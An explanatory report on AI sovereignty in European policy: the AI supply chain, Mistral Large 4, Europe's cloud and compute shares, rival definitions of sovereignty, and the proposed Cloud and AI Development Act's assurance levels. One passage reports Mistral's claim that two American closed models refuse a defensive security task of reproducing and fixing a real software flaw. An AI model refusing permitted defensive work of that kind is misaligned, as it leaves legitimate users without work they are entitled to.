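# AI sovereignty in European policy: what the term means and how it shapes public funding for European models

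## How AI models are made and who supplies Europe

AI sovereignty is the aim of developing, controlling and continuing to use artificial intelligence without depending on foreign firms or states. European governments and the European Union increasingly give it as their reason for spending public money on AI, whether on computing centres, model developers or company shares. The European Commission, the EU's executive, treats it as part of technological sovereignty, meaning Europe's ability to develop, control and scale critical technologies while reducing its strategic dependencies.

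How much control a government can have over AI depends on how models are made, since most of the steps have different suppliers and few of those suppliers are European. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, including helium, chip design and data centre capacity. The United States and China hold positions in most or all of the layers, while most European countries hold several positions in fewer layers. The report also separates where a supplier has its headquarters from where the work takes place, neither of which gives a government control by itself. The two can differ a lot. Firms headquartered in Switzerland supply nine of the elements, while production in Switzerland accounts for one.

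Mistral Large 4 is a good example to follow through these layers. The Paris company Mistral AI released it in October 2026 after building it from scratch in Europe, so it is about as European as a large model currently gets.

### From chips to weights

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Large 4 has a trillion of them. When someone types a question, a computer converts the text into numbers and combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

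Training sets the weights, which begin as more or less random numbers. The computer predicts the next fragment of an existing text, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over trillions of fragments. The processing power used to train and run models is called compute, and is measured in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations.

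Mistral says it used 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for Large 4. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'*, gives a round figure of 4,000 and a training time of roughly two months, which works out at about five and a half million chip-hours. According to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), chips of this kind cost tens of thousands of dollars each. At 30,000 dollars each, 3,800 chips would cost 114 million dollars, excluding buildings and electricity.

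Nvidia, an American company, designs chips but does not manufacture them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) traces almost all of the computing power behind leading models to one Taiwanese chip manufacturer, TSMC. Europe's strongest position in this supply chain is in the equipment used to make the chips. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print its finest circuits, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. The Straits Times' *Where is Europe’s AI boom?* (2026) reported that Dutch machinery output in September 2026 was 43% higher than a year earlier, largely because of ASML.

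But ASML sells machines to other companies, which make the chips. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) puts the EU's share of world semiconductor production, counting all kinds of chips, at around 10%, and describes the bloc as excessively dependent on the United States and East Asia for both simple and advanced chips. In June 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, called Europe "quite behind" in AI (Zafar, 2026, *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race*).

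The chips need a data centre, a building with a large power supply, cooling, and fast links that let thousands of chips work on one calculation. Mistral trained Large 4 in its own data centres in Europe, which is unusual for a European model. Developers also need text to train on. They gather most of it from the web, and many start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that an American non-profit maintains. Mistral trained Large 4 on text in more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU.

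This first, expensive stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but isn't yet very good at following instructions. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable results and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the successes. Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of this training after the first public version, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%.

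Anyone with a copy of a base model's weights can train it further, for example on Polish or Greek text, to produce an adapted model. This costs far less than training a model from scratch, because the base model already has most of the abilities the adapted model will have. Many of the models that European institutions present as sovereign are adapted models, often built on American or Chinese base models.

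### Renting a model and running one's own copy

Finished models reach users by two main routes, and Mistral has used both for Large 4. From 6 October 2026, outsiders could reach it only through Mistral's API, an interface that lets a user's software send a question over the internet to the provider's computers, which run the model and return the answer. The user never holds the weights. Most people and companies use the leading American models this way, which is convenient because they don't have to buy hardware and the provider handles upgrades. The provider also sets the price, decides which requests the model will refuse, can replace the model with another version, and can close the account.

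At the end of October Mistral published the weights. Anyone who downloads them has a copy that Mistral cannot switch off, and can run it without sending questions outside the building, but they have to pay for the hardware. Large 4's trillion weights take up about a terabyte even at one byte each, several times what a single top-end chip can hold in memory. The model uses only 49 billion of them, about 5%, for each fragment of text, which reduces the arithmetic but not the storage. Running it therefore takes a server with multiple expensive chips and someone who knows how to operate it, which a ministry or a bank can manage but a village school can't.

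Many organisations run downloaded model weights on computers rented from a cloud company. They choose the model and keep their own copy, but the cloud company controls the machines.

Mistral's sales pitch rests on this difference. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) described the pitch as aimed at businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI, meaning models whose developers don't release the weights. Mistral's example is a computer security test in which a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. By Mistral's account, Large 4 scores 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI score near zero because they refuse the task. Such refusals may be a sensible protection against attackers, but they also mean that the developer decides whether a defender who rents the model can use it for this work.

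Large 4 is an open-weight model, which means the public can download its weights. An open-source model also comes with its code and enough information about its training data for outsiders to study and rebuild it. A buyer who has only the weights can run and adapt a model but cannot check what went into it or build the next version from scratch. A company that writes its own licence can also restrict who uses the model and for what, and Franzen reported that Large 4's weights would come under a custom Mistral licence.

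People often confuse "open-source" with "open-weight". The headline of Deutscher (2026), *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*, uses "open-source" for an open-weight model, and Mistral's launch announcement compares the model with "open-source" and "open-weight" rivals in the same sentence. A government that pays for an "open-source" model should probably ask whether it is open-source or open-weight.

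### Europe's share of cloud, compute and models

Most organisations that use AI run it on computers rented over the internet from cloud companies. According to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), EU providers' share of their home cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not changed since, while three companies from outside the EU (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) hold over 70%.

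The numbers match those in Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). However, Synergy, a market research firm, counts Europe as a whole, including the United Kingdom, one of the two largest markets in its data. The Commission presents the same percentages as the EU's. The share for the EU alone could differ somewhat, though hardly by enough to change the overall conclusion.

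Synergy found that European cloud companies more than tripled their revenue at home between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. The largest of them, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. European providers' 15% share is worth about €9 billion a year, while the American providers invest some €10 billion in Europe every quarter. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, called that "an impossible hill to climb" for anyone hoping to challenge their lead. Mobile Europe's *European cloud providers tread water in growing market* counted more than 140 very large data centres that the three American companies run in Europe. Much of the American capacity is therefore on European territory but controlled by companies with headquarters in the United States, a distinction Liu and Turobov draw.

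Estimates of Europe's share of the world's AI compute are much rougher. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to work out where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves some 18% for everyone else, Europe included. The American share is still growing and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

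Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about the continent's future in AI, assumes that Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6–7% in early 2025. Europe's share of world economic output is about a quarter. The project listed known and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts and expects their combined capacity to reach around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

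Those figures are somewhat inconsistent. The project also estimates that the world total was about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and is growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach about 66 gigawatts by the end of the year, and 2 gigawatts would be only 3% of it. The project acknowledges that its list may omit some sites and include others that are never built. The evidence allows only a rough estimate of three to five per cent.

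That estimate also counts compute by location. Counting by owner would almost certainly give a lower figure, since Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever the chips were.

Few leading models are European either. The Straits Times counted one European model among the top 64 language models. Large 4 is the obvious candidate for Europe's best, but its ranking depends quite heavily on the test.

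The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines many tests into a single index. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview version of Large 4 scored 38 on this index, the best result for any model from outside the United States and China. Open models from four Chinese developers, Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, scored higher.

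On 27 October the company published a revised index in which 60% of the tests have private questions or secret answers, so that developers are less likely to have trained on them. The Large 4 preview dropped to 25, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, and the gap between the best closed model and the best downloadable one widened from 12 points to 26. These figures come from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote and no human checked before publication, so the details deserve some caution. If they are right, open models had seemed close to the most capable models in good part because the tests were familiar, though it is also possible that the new tests happen to cover things that open models do badly.

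Both scores are for the preview, and the version Mistral released at the end of October is better. In blind comparisons of coding answers, graders preferred it to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 64% of cases each, and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 56%, but it lost to Claude Opus 5.5 in 78%. Mistral published these results itself and they cover only code, though it had little reason to invent the loss to Claude. On a computer security index that Mistral also charted, models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi scored 57% and 56%, ahead of Large 4's 51%. So Europe's best model now competes seriously with the Chinese open-weight models, ahead on some tasks and behind on others, but it remains far behind the American frontier.

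### Who decides and who pays

The Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of national ministers, then amend them and must both agree before they take effect. The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, is at the start of this process. One of its aims is to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

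The Commission manages funding programmes under the EU budget, but that budget is small compared with those of the member states. National governments make their own grants and investments. Switzerland and the United Kingdom are outside the EU and set their own AI policies.

Both sources of EU money fund EuroHPC, a joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy and run supercomputers. It oversees 19 AI Factories, publicly supported centres that offer computer time and data to universities and smaller firms, often free or subsidised. Industrial Info Resources reported that 18 member states have also agreed to buy computing time through EuroHPC at the planned AI Gigafactories, which would be much larger centres. ERA Portal Austria (2026) gives the Gigafactories' budget as up to €10 billion in EU and national money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Three American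 chipmakers, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, have signed letters of intent to supply the Gigafactories.

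## What "AI sovereignty" means in European policy

"AI sovereignty" grew out of "digital sovereignty", an older phrase with a narrower meaning. The older phrase spread through European politics in the early 2010s, above all after 2013, when the former American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American and British internet surveillance. The main worry was who could read Europeans' data, such as emails and files, and under whose laws. China's government had already used similar language for a different purpose. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) traces "internet sovereignty" to a 2010 Chinese white paper that claimed state authority over the internet within China's borders.

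Germany and France tried to turn the European idea into infrastructure with Gaia-X, which Germany presented in 2019 and the two countries launched in 2020. It was meant to link many European cloud providers under common rules so that customers could keep control of their data. Gaia-X then admitted the big American and Chinese cloud companies as members, which critics thought defeated the purpose. Its chief executive later conceded that there was "never a common definition of what digital sovereignty means", according to a 2024 AI Now Institute report quoted in Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*. WIK's *Digital sovereignty*, a study of official positions in the EU, all 27 member states and the United Kingdom, also found no uniform concept, though it identified recurring concerns about privacy, cybersecurity and strategic dependence.

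The emphasis moved towards industry in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness that the European Commission had requested. The Commission still takes as its starting point that the EU relies on foreign providers for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, a figure it associates with the report. The figure combines things as different as patents and data centres, so it is a poor guide to any one dependency.

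Two AI plans followed in 2025. The AI Continent Action Plan, published in April, dealt mainly with supply, including computing centres, data and skills. The Apply AI Strategy, published in October, dealt mainly with getting companies and public bodies to use AI. In June 2026 the European Commission grouped chips, cloud services, AI and open-source software in one package named after technological sovereignty. It also announced a shift from a "reactive focus on resilience and risk mitigation" to a more assertive approach.

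Meanwhile, the member states had written their own non-binding definition. Austria initiated the text, all the member states discussed it in Vienna in September 2025, and they adopted it shortly before a summit in Berlin on 18 November, according to the Council of the European Union (2025). The governments all support the text but concluded it outside the EU's institutions, according to the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025).

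The *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty* contains two slightly different definitions of sovereignty. The first is the ability of the EU and its members to act autonomously and choose their own solutions freely. The second is the ability of member states to regulate their digital infrastructure, data and technologies, together with the ability of people, businesses and institutions to act without undue reliance on outsiders. A country could meet the regulatory part of the second definition without having any AI companies.

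### The Commission's definition

The European Commission's 2026 definition has five aims: to develop critical technologies, control them, scale them up, diversify supply, and resist foreign interference. Europe would do the first three itself, while the last two concern its exposure to others, and a country could in principle do both without producing any technology of its own.

Sovereignty in this sense has four requirements. Europe must build up its own innovation and industrial capacity at every step of the supply chain, moving towards a "full European technology stack" (all the layers a digital service rests on, from chips to applications). It must secure its supply of digital technology by buying from more places, particularly where it now relies on one or a few non-EU suppliers. It must control critical data and the infrastructure that holds them, and be able to use the data. And it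 must lead in setting technical standards.

The European Commission denies that any of this means isolation, protectionism or decoupling. It is right about isolation, since the package also calls for more trade and investment partnerships and for attracting foreign technology companies to Europe. But under CADA, public buyers would in some circumstances have to score bidders on their contribution to a European cloud and AI ecosystem as well as on price. A foreign bidder could reasonably call that protectionism, even if it is mild and there are good reasons for it.

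Electron Libre's *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* counted the uses of "sovereign" and "sovereignty" in the 129-page CADA proposal and found no definition. But the proposal's four assurance levels for cloud services in effect define sovereignty by the tests a service must pass.

### Where the aims conflict

Building a full European stack conflicts with diversifying supply. Diversifying means buying from several suppliers in several countries, so that none of them can dictate terms. Building a European stack means steering orders to European suppliers until they are big enough to compete, and in some layers there is only one serious candidate. A government that moved all its language-model use from three American companies to Mistral would make its supply more European but less diverse. The European Commission avoids this problem by singling out reliance on *non-EU* suppliers.

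The two aims fit together better if European suppliers serve as a reserve, with enough capacity for buyers to fall back on while most keep buying wherever they like. The Commission sometimes seems to have this in mind, as when it writes of "strategic counterweights", but a reserve is a much smaller project than a full stack.

Europe is also a long way from having the full stack in chips. The European Commission wants a European plant that can make AI chips at the 3-nanometre generation or finer, and thinks pilot production might start between 2030 and 2033. Until then, European data centres will still depend mostly on imported chips, and only diversification, of the two aims, can make much difference.

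The AI Gigafactories show the same tension. The European Commission says they must be immune to foreign interference and must keep strategic data and models under exclusive EU oversight, yet the chipmakers lined up to supply them are American. The EU can still keep control of the data and models, because a chipmaker can't normally read the data on chips it has sold, but the gigafactories would depend on American companies to deliver more chips.

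Taking control can also damage supply directly. The European Commission cites Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, as an example of a supply shock. The Dutch government intervened in the company, and the tensions that followed disrupted the semiconductor supply chain that the intervention was presumably meant to protect.

Scaling up takes a lot of capital, and much of it is foreign. According to the European Commission, the EU accounts for 5% of the venture capital funds raised worldwide, compared with 52% for the United States and 40% for China, and AI start-ups increasingly relocate or sell themselves to foreign buyers as they grow. A company that refuses foreign investment may stay European but remain small.

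The European Commission counts on open source to reduce dependence on foreign vendors, since anyone can run, inspect and modify the software. Foreign competitors can use it too, and the Commission observes that large companies, most of them non-European, build products on open-source code and add proprietary layers to make money. Publishing a European model gives each European buyer more control over its own copy without giving Europe exclusive control over the technology.

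The Commission also uses the term "open source" somewhat loosely. It defines open source by the licences that the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, approves, but it lists Mistral among Europe's open-source successes, as a "sovereign alternative to closed-source systems". Mistral's Large 4 reportedly doesn't carry such a licence, although the older and much smaller Mistral 7B does.

### Rival definitions

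To support its definition, the Commission cites *Open but Not Powerless* (2025), a brief from its own research service, the Joint Research Centre, but the brief's definition is noticeably different. *Open but Not Powerless* defines digital sovereignty as the EU's capacity to exercise its independence in the digital domain while remaining open and connected, meaning that it can decide, invest and innovate according to European values. It divides the subject into four layers: governance; infrastructure, software and data; products and markets; and people, meaning citizens' skills, rights and trust.

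Industrial capacity is only part of AI sovereignty. The Joint Research Centre calls complete self-sufficiency unrealistic because Europe relies on foreign semiconductors, and it recommends diversification and partnerships. It also raises problems that data centres can't fix, such as the fact that only 55.6% of Europeans had basic digital skills in 2023. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the emphasis in Brussels therefore moved from making decisions about AI towards producing it, even though the Commission cites the earlier text in support of the later one.

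The research service had admitted that the concept lacked a clear, shared definition. The Commission has since defined it, but how officials should apply that definition remains unsettled. In July 2026, Bryson, Danneels and colleagues wrote in *Navigating opportunities, trade-offs and open questions* that the practical implications for public administration were still not well enough understood.

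EuroStack is the most ambitious version of the industrial reading. It started with a conference at the European Parliament in September 2024 and soon split into several initiatives, whose leaders have since taken legal action over the name. Francesca Bria, Paul Timmers and colleagues published the best-known plan in February 2025, asking for €300 billion over ten years. The Joint Research Centre describes it as joining cloud services, AI infrastructure and shared data into one federated European system, a network of separate providers under common rules.

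Official figures have since exceeded it. The European Commission estimates that Europe needs an additional €120 billion for semiconductors, around €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud and AI initiatives, including the AI Factories and Gigafactories. The total is about €420 billion, although private investors would provide most of the data-centre money and the two plans differ slightly in what they cover.

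The economists Cecilia Rikap and Aline Blankertz accept EuroStack's diagnosis but object to its remedy, in which they see a protectionist undertone. They would rather put public money into core technologies, especially cloud services, than give large sums to would-be national champions. The disagreement is about how many layers of the technology stack Europe needs to own, which a larger total budget would not resolve.

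#### Sovereignty as a score

Singh and Sengupta treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, divide it into four pillars: data (D), compute (C), models (M) and norms (N), where norms means building in local languages, values and cultural priorities. Each pillar gets a score between 0 and 1, which rises with spending but ever more slowly. Their index is a weighted sum:

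S = w_D·D + w_C·C + w_M·M + w_N·N

The weights add up to 1 and reflect a government's priorities. The model score includes an extra term, θ·D·C, which increases a country's control over models only when it has both data and compute.

Openness to foreign technology, O, runs from 0 (complete self-reliance) to 1. Its benefits, g·ln(1 + kO), flatten out as openness grows, while its risks, pO, rise in proportion. Suppose a government gives sovereignty a weight of α and the benefits of openness a weight of 1 − α, and multiplies the risks by its own sensitivity to them, λ. Setting the marginal benefit equal to the marginal risk gives the best level of openness:

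O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

If the result is below 0, the best choice is 0, and if it is above 1, the best choice is 1. The more a government values sovereignty or fears exposure, the less open it should be, but complete self-reliance is right only if even the first small step towards openness would do more harm than good.

The formula makes the trade-off clear, but putting European numbers into it would be guesswork. Singh and Sengupta, of the consulting firm Accenture, apply the model to India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A weighted sum also lets strength in one pillar make up for weakness in another. With equal weights, a country that scores 0.9 on data and norms and 0.1 on compute and models gets 0.5 overall, the same as a country with 0.5 on everything, even though the first country would have almost no compute to run a model on.

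*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works, makes the related objection that single scores obscure who holds control and who benefits from it. If Europe uses fewer American platforms, that could benefit citizens, European companies or public institutions, whose interests sometimes differ.

#### Sovereignty as resilience

Tran's own concern is whether an institution can still change course after committing to a technology. To do so, it needs a workable alternative and a way for evidence of a problem to reach someone with the power to act on it. A customer leaving a cloud provider, for example, may have to rewrite its applications, transfer large datasets, replace its identity and monitoring services, rebuild its adapted models and retrain staff. A state can therefore have full legal jurisdiction over a public service but no practical way to move it to another provider.

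This comes close to treating sovereignty as resilience, the ability to withstand the loss of a supplier. Resilience is cheaper than producing everything. A ministry that can switch between two foreign models within a week is fairly resilient without any European model. But it depends on foreign suppliers continuing to offer alternatives, which is probably why the Commission now finds resilience too reactive. Resilience is also hard to check, since Tran found that published national indicators largely don't measure how feasible it is to leave a supplier.

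Simpson's *How a hybrid approach to AI sovereignty is shaping EU digital policy* reports that some experts favour sovereign AI for critical uses such as defence and health care, but not necessarily for commerce or research. This compromise would greatly reduce the cost, but governments would have to agree on which uses are critical.

#### Sovereignty as a product

Yew and colleagues are more suspicious of the word, because companies that now sell "sovereign" AI factories, clouds and language models get to decide what sovereignty means. The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished four older senses of the term: regulating what crosses the border, exercising effective control at home, keeping outside powers out of one's decisions, and being recognised by other states. A vendor can provide sovereignty in one sense and leave the customer to assume the others. For example, a data centre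 on national soil helps a state regulate what crosses its border, but does much less to keep outside powers out of its decisions if the operator answers to a foreign government.

One paper compares sovereign AI projects to the oil concessions of the twentieth century, which gave American and British companies exclusive rights to land in Middle Eastern states that were sovereign on paper. It sets a wartime map by the oil company Esso beside a map Nvidia showed investors in 2024 of the sovereign AI projects it was involved in around the world. Many governments' plans for AI independence depend on Nvidia, an American chip supplier.

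The analogy is imperfect, as Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies came to extract something, whereas AI companies come to sell. We also can't tell from history how often buyers of "sovereign" AI have lost out. But the basic worry seems right, and it applies to European vendors too, since they have just as much reason to use the word "sovereign" loosely.

### Four neighbouring ideas

The member states rejected autarky, or making everything at home, in the *Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty*, where they called self-sufficiency "neither realistic nor desirable". The Commission's "full European technology stack" came seven months later and is closer to autarky than anything in the declaration, although a European stack inside an open market would still leave people free to buy from abroad.

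Strategic autonomy is broader than AI sovereignty. It is the ability to act on one's own decisions in foreign policy, defence and trade, so a country might well have excellent AI but little autonomy in defence. The European Commission treats technological sovereignty as a precondition for strategic autonomy.

Data sovereignty is a narrower term that concerns who controls the collection, storage and use of data. People often confuse it with data localisation, a rule that data must stay in the country. Singh and Sengupta point out that localisation doesn't stop a foreign company from managing or accessing the data. The party claiming control doesn't have to be a state. Yew and colleagues note that Indigenous nations in Canada have claimed ownership, control, access and possession of their data against the federal government since 1998.

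The EU already has the power to regulate AI. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The EU can fine a foreign developer or restrict its access to the market, but it can't make the developer stay, and banning a model leaves Europeans with one fewer to use. The Joint Research Centre concludes that regulatory influence isn't enough for sovereignty without industrial and technological capabilities.

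### Four abilities, and when a model is European

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to a particular user and a particular model. Four abilities then matter, and having one doesn't guarantee the others:

- to keep using the model if the supplier withdraws it;
- to inspect the model and change it;
- to exclude foreign authority, so that no other state can reach the data or give orders to whoever runs the system;
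- to build the successor once the model is out of date, which in AI can take less than a year.

Whether a model is European is a separate question, which the Dutch interior ministry put to TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Officials wanted to buy European models, but suppliers could largely decide for themselves what to call European. Van der Weide, van Baalen and colleagues (2026) answered with three criteria in *Open en Europese taalmodellen bij de overheid*.

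One criterion is the developer. TNO's *Open and European language models* (2026), an English summary, says that an organisation established in Europe and subject to European law should have "developed, governed, or substantively directed" the model. Another criterion is data and infrastructure. Training data should be handled in line with EU law and ideally come mostly from Europe or be under European management, and the model should run on European infrastructure or with certified providers. The last criterion is training on European languages and values, including the developer's choices about which data to use and how to adjust the model's behaviour.

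Van der Weide and colleagues treat these criteria as scales and set no pass mark, which seems sensible. How well a model meets the infrastructure criterion depends largely on where the customer runs it. A Mistral model is European, but a customer who uses it through Microsoft's Azure runs it on an American platform. Van der Weide and colleagues also class Amazon's "European Sovereign Cloud" as non-European hosting.

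Openness is another separate scale. Van der Weide and colleagues cite GPT-NL as an example, a Dutch model whose makers keep the full training data private because it includes copyrighted work whose owners they pay. It does well on European origin, infrastructure and control of data, in some respects better than models that are technically more open.

The criteria have some gaps. Van der Weide and colleagues include Switzerland in Europe when they count language models released since 2025. Using Epoch AI's data, they find that 39% are American, just over 37% Chinese and 8% European. But when they rate individual models, they use the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), which excludes Switzerland. The rating table also has no column for the origin of the base model, although they warn elsewhere that relying on American and Chinese base models affects how European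 anything built on them can be.

A company that is European today may not stay European. Van der Weide and colleagues note that 30% of Europe's "unicorns" (start-ups worth over a billion dollars) moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, most of them to the United States.

### Five test cases

The table applies the four abilities to five cases. It assumes that the user runs every downloadable model on hardware that it owns.

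| Case | Keep using | Inspect and change | Exclude foreign authority | Build the successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American closed model hosted in Frankfurt | No | Hardly | No | No |
| Chinese weights on a European-owned server | Yes | Change, yes; inspect, partly | Yes | No |
| French firm's open-weight model, Nvidia chips, American shareholders | Yes | Change, yes; inspect, partly | Yes, for the user's own copy | Yes, while the firm can buy chips and stays European |
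| Polish adaptation of a foreign model | Yes, within the licence | Change, yes; inspect, partly | Yes | Only the adaptation |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, given chips and money |

Hosting a model in Frankfurt determines where the data are stored, but little else. The provider is still an American company, so American authorities can demand the data under the CLOUD Act even when they are held abroad. The provider can also withdraw or replace the model. Van der Weide and colleagues rate GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, as impossible for the customer to fine-tune, and could not establish where its data are stored or whether its training included European languages. A vendor could still advertise the Frankfurt arrangement as sovereign, the kind of claim van der Weide and colleagues warn against as "sovereignty-washing".

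The Chinese weights give a European agency more control than their origin might suggest. Once the agency has a copy on its own disconnected server, nobody in Beijing can switch it off or read users' questions. The remaining risk is what training put into the model. Van der Weide and colleagues warn that harmful influences in training data are hard to recognise afterwards, partly because researchers don't know exactly what to look for.

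Political content is easier to spot. Yew and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 contradicted South Korea's position by describing the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed with Japan, and that this encouraged Koreans to build their own models. A European agency can train a Chinese model further to correct answers it dislikes, but it can't make the developer publish the next version.

Mistral, the French case, has American connections that matter more for its future models than for its current one. Installed chips keep working, and a shareholder can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But a takeover, which van der Weide and colleagues consider a continuing risk, could move the team and its next model out of European control, and a halt in chip deliveries could stop the next training run. The American shareholders' influence depends on their votes and rights.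 Mistral also keeps its training data private, which limits inspection.

The Polish adaptation would look very European by TNO's criteria. A Polish organisation develops it, the added text is Polish, and the server can be in Warsaw. But a foreign developer trained the base model, on data the Polish team may never have seen. The base model's licence can also impose conditions. Meta's Llama licence, for example, limits the number of users. If the foreign developer stops publishing models, the Polish team can repeat its work on a different base model, provided one is available. Being able to do this is useful and adds resilience, but it doesn't mean the team could build a successor from scratch.

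Apertus, from the Swiss AI initiative, fails TNO's test of origin because Switzerland is outside the European Economic Area, yet it gives users in the EU more control than any of the other models. Its developers publish the weights, training data and code under a permissive licence, so any group with enough chips and money could rebuild it or train a successor, even if the Swiss developers stopped working on it. Van der Weide and colleagues judge that fully open models such as Apertus don't yet perform as well as the rest, so a ministry that wants this much control currently has to accept a weaker model.

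## Tests of sovereignty for public buyers in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The five test cases assumed that the user owns the hardware, but many public bodies rent theirs from a cloud company. For them, the European Commission has proposed a checklist in the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA). The act would grade cloud services from 1 to 4, though it doesn't define sovereignty. With some exceptions, public bodies could then buy only services with the grade that their work requires.

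Most of the difficult tests depend on the meaning of "control". The Commission takes its definition from a 2021 regulation on defence funding, where control means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. A cloud provider in Dublin with a parent company in California is therefore under foreign control. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) say an auditor should ask for details of every shareholder with at least 5% of the capital or votes, traced back to the ultimate owners, as well as veto rights, board seats, large loans and very long supply contracts. Having American shareholders wouldn't by itself put a company such as Mistral under foreign control, but giving them a right to block its strategic decisions might.

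### The four levels

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider itself | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |
| Foreign-controlled provider | Yes, with one condition | Yes, with proven safeguards | Only from countries the Commission approves | No |
| Staff | No nationality rule | In the EU; EU citizens if the buyer asks | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
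| Foreign vendor's software | No specific rule | Yes, with code audits and an exit plan | Yes, with code audits and an exit plan | Only if no foreign entity controls its development |
| Cybersecurity certificate | None, but state-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |

Level 1 is mostly about location. The provider needs a legal establishment in the EU and must keep its equipment and its customers' data there, unless the public body explicitly asks for something else. It declares its own compliance and sends the evidence to a national authority, though small and medium-sized firms can skip the authority's check. Providers with an American parent company can qualify. The only extra condition on foreign-controlled providers is that their home country must not make them report software flaws to its authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. The Commission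 doesn't name a country, but China has had a rule of this kind since 2021, so Chinese-owned clouds would probably fail even level 1.

At level 2, staff and technical support must also be in the EU, and nobody may use the customer's data to train an AI system that a foreign entity operates. A foreign-controlled provider must also show that neither its parent nor a foreign government can access the data, interrupt or degrade the service, or make the provider obey foreign sanctions. All providers must list their software components, block remote features that an outsider could use for sabotage, and have a plan for replacing any foreign software that becomes unavailable.

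Level 3 excludes foreign-controlled providers, with an exception for approved countries, but it doesn't exclude foreign software. The European Commission notes that joint ventures between European and foreign companies can qualify, apparently at this level. It seems to have in mind arrangements like Bleu, a French company through which Orange and Capgemini offer Microsoft's cloud software. If Microsoft stopped supplying updates, Bleu's customers would depend on how good the exit plan was.

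Level 4 closes that gap by requiring that no foreign entity have effective control over the design, maintenance or future development of the software. At every level, the only requirement for hardware is that it be in the EU, so a level 4 provider could use Nvidia chips. But those chips need drivers and programming libraries, which are software that Nvidia also writes and controls. Read literally, the rule would keep any AI service that runs on Nvidia chips out of level 4. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended that, given how few alternatives there are, and legislators will probably have to specify whether a driver counts as part of the chip.

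For levels 2 to 4, the provider chooses and pays the auditor, whose fee can't depend on the result. The authority in the provider's home member state then has 60 days to assess the evidence, and the other member states have another 60 days to object. The Commission settles any remaining disputes. An auditor reviews each service every year. For Microsoft and Google, the home authority would presumably be Irish. Other governments couldn't take over the case, but they could force the Commission to decide it by objecting.

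The Commission had used a different method for its own purchases. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025, written for a tender worth up to €180 million, graded bids from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives, including legal jurisdiction, supply chain and environmental sustainability. Bidders had to reach minimum grades, and a weighted score across the eight objectives then counted towards the award. CADA's levels use only pass-or-fail tests, so an excellent supply chain can't compensate for a foreign owner. CADA uses scoring only in a separate award criterion.

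### Which services need which level

Member states and EU institutions, rather than individual offices, would choose the level for each public activity. Each would have to carry out a risk assessment within a year of the act's entry into force and every two years after that. They would first identify the activities that use cloud services and contribute to "the preservation of public order", drawing from defence, policing, justice and border control, and from the sectors in the EU's main cybersecurity law, such as energy and health. They would then assign each of these activities to level 2, 3 or 4. Everything else would go to level 1.

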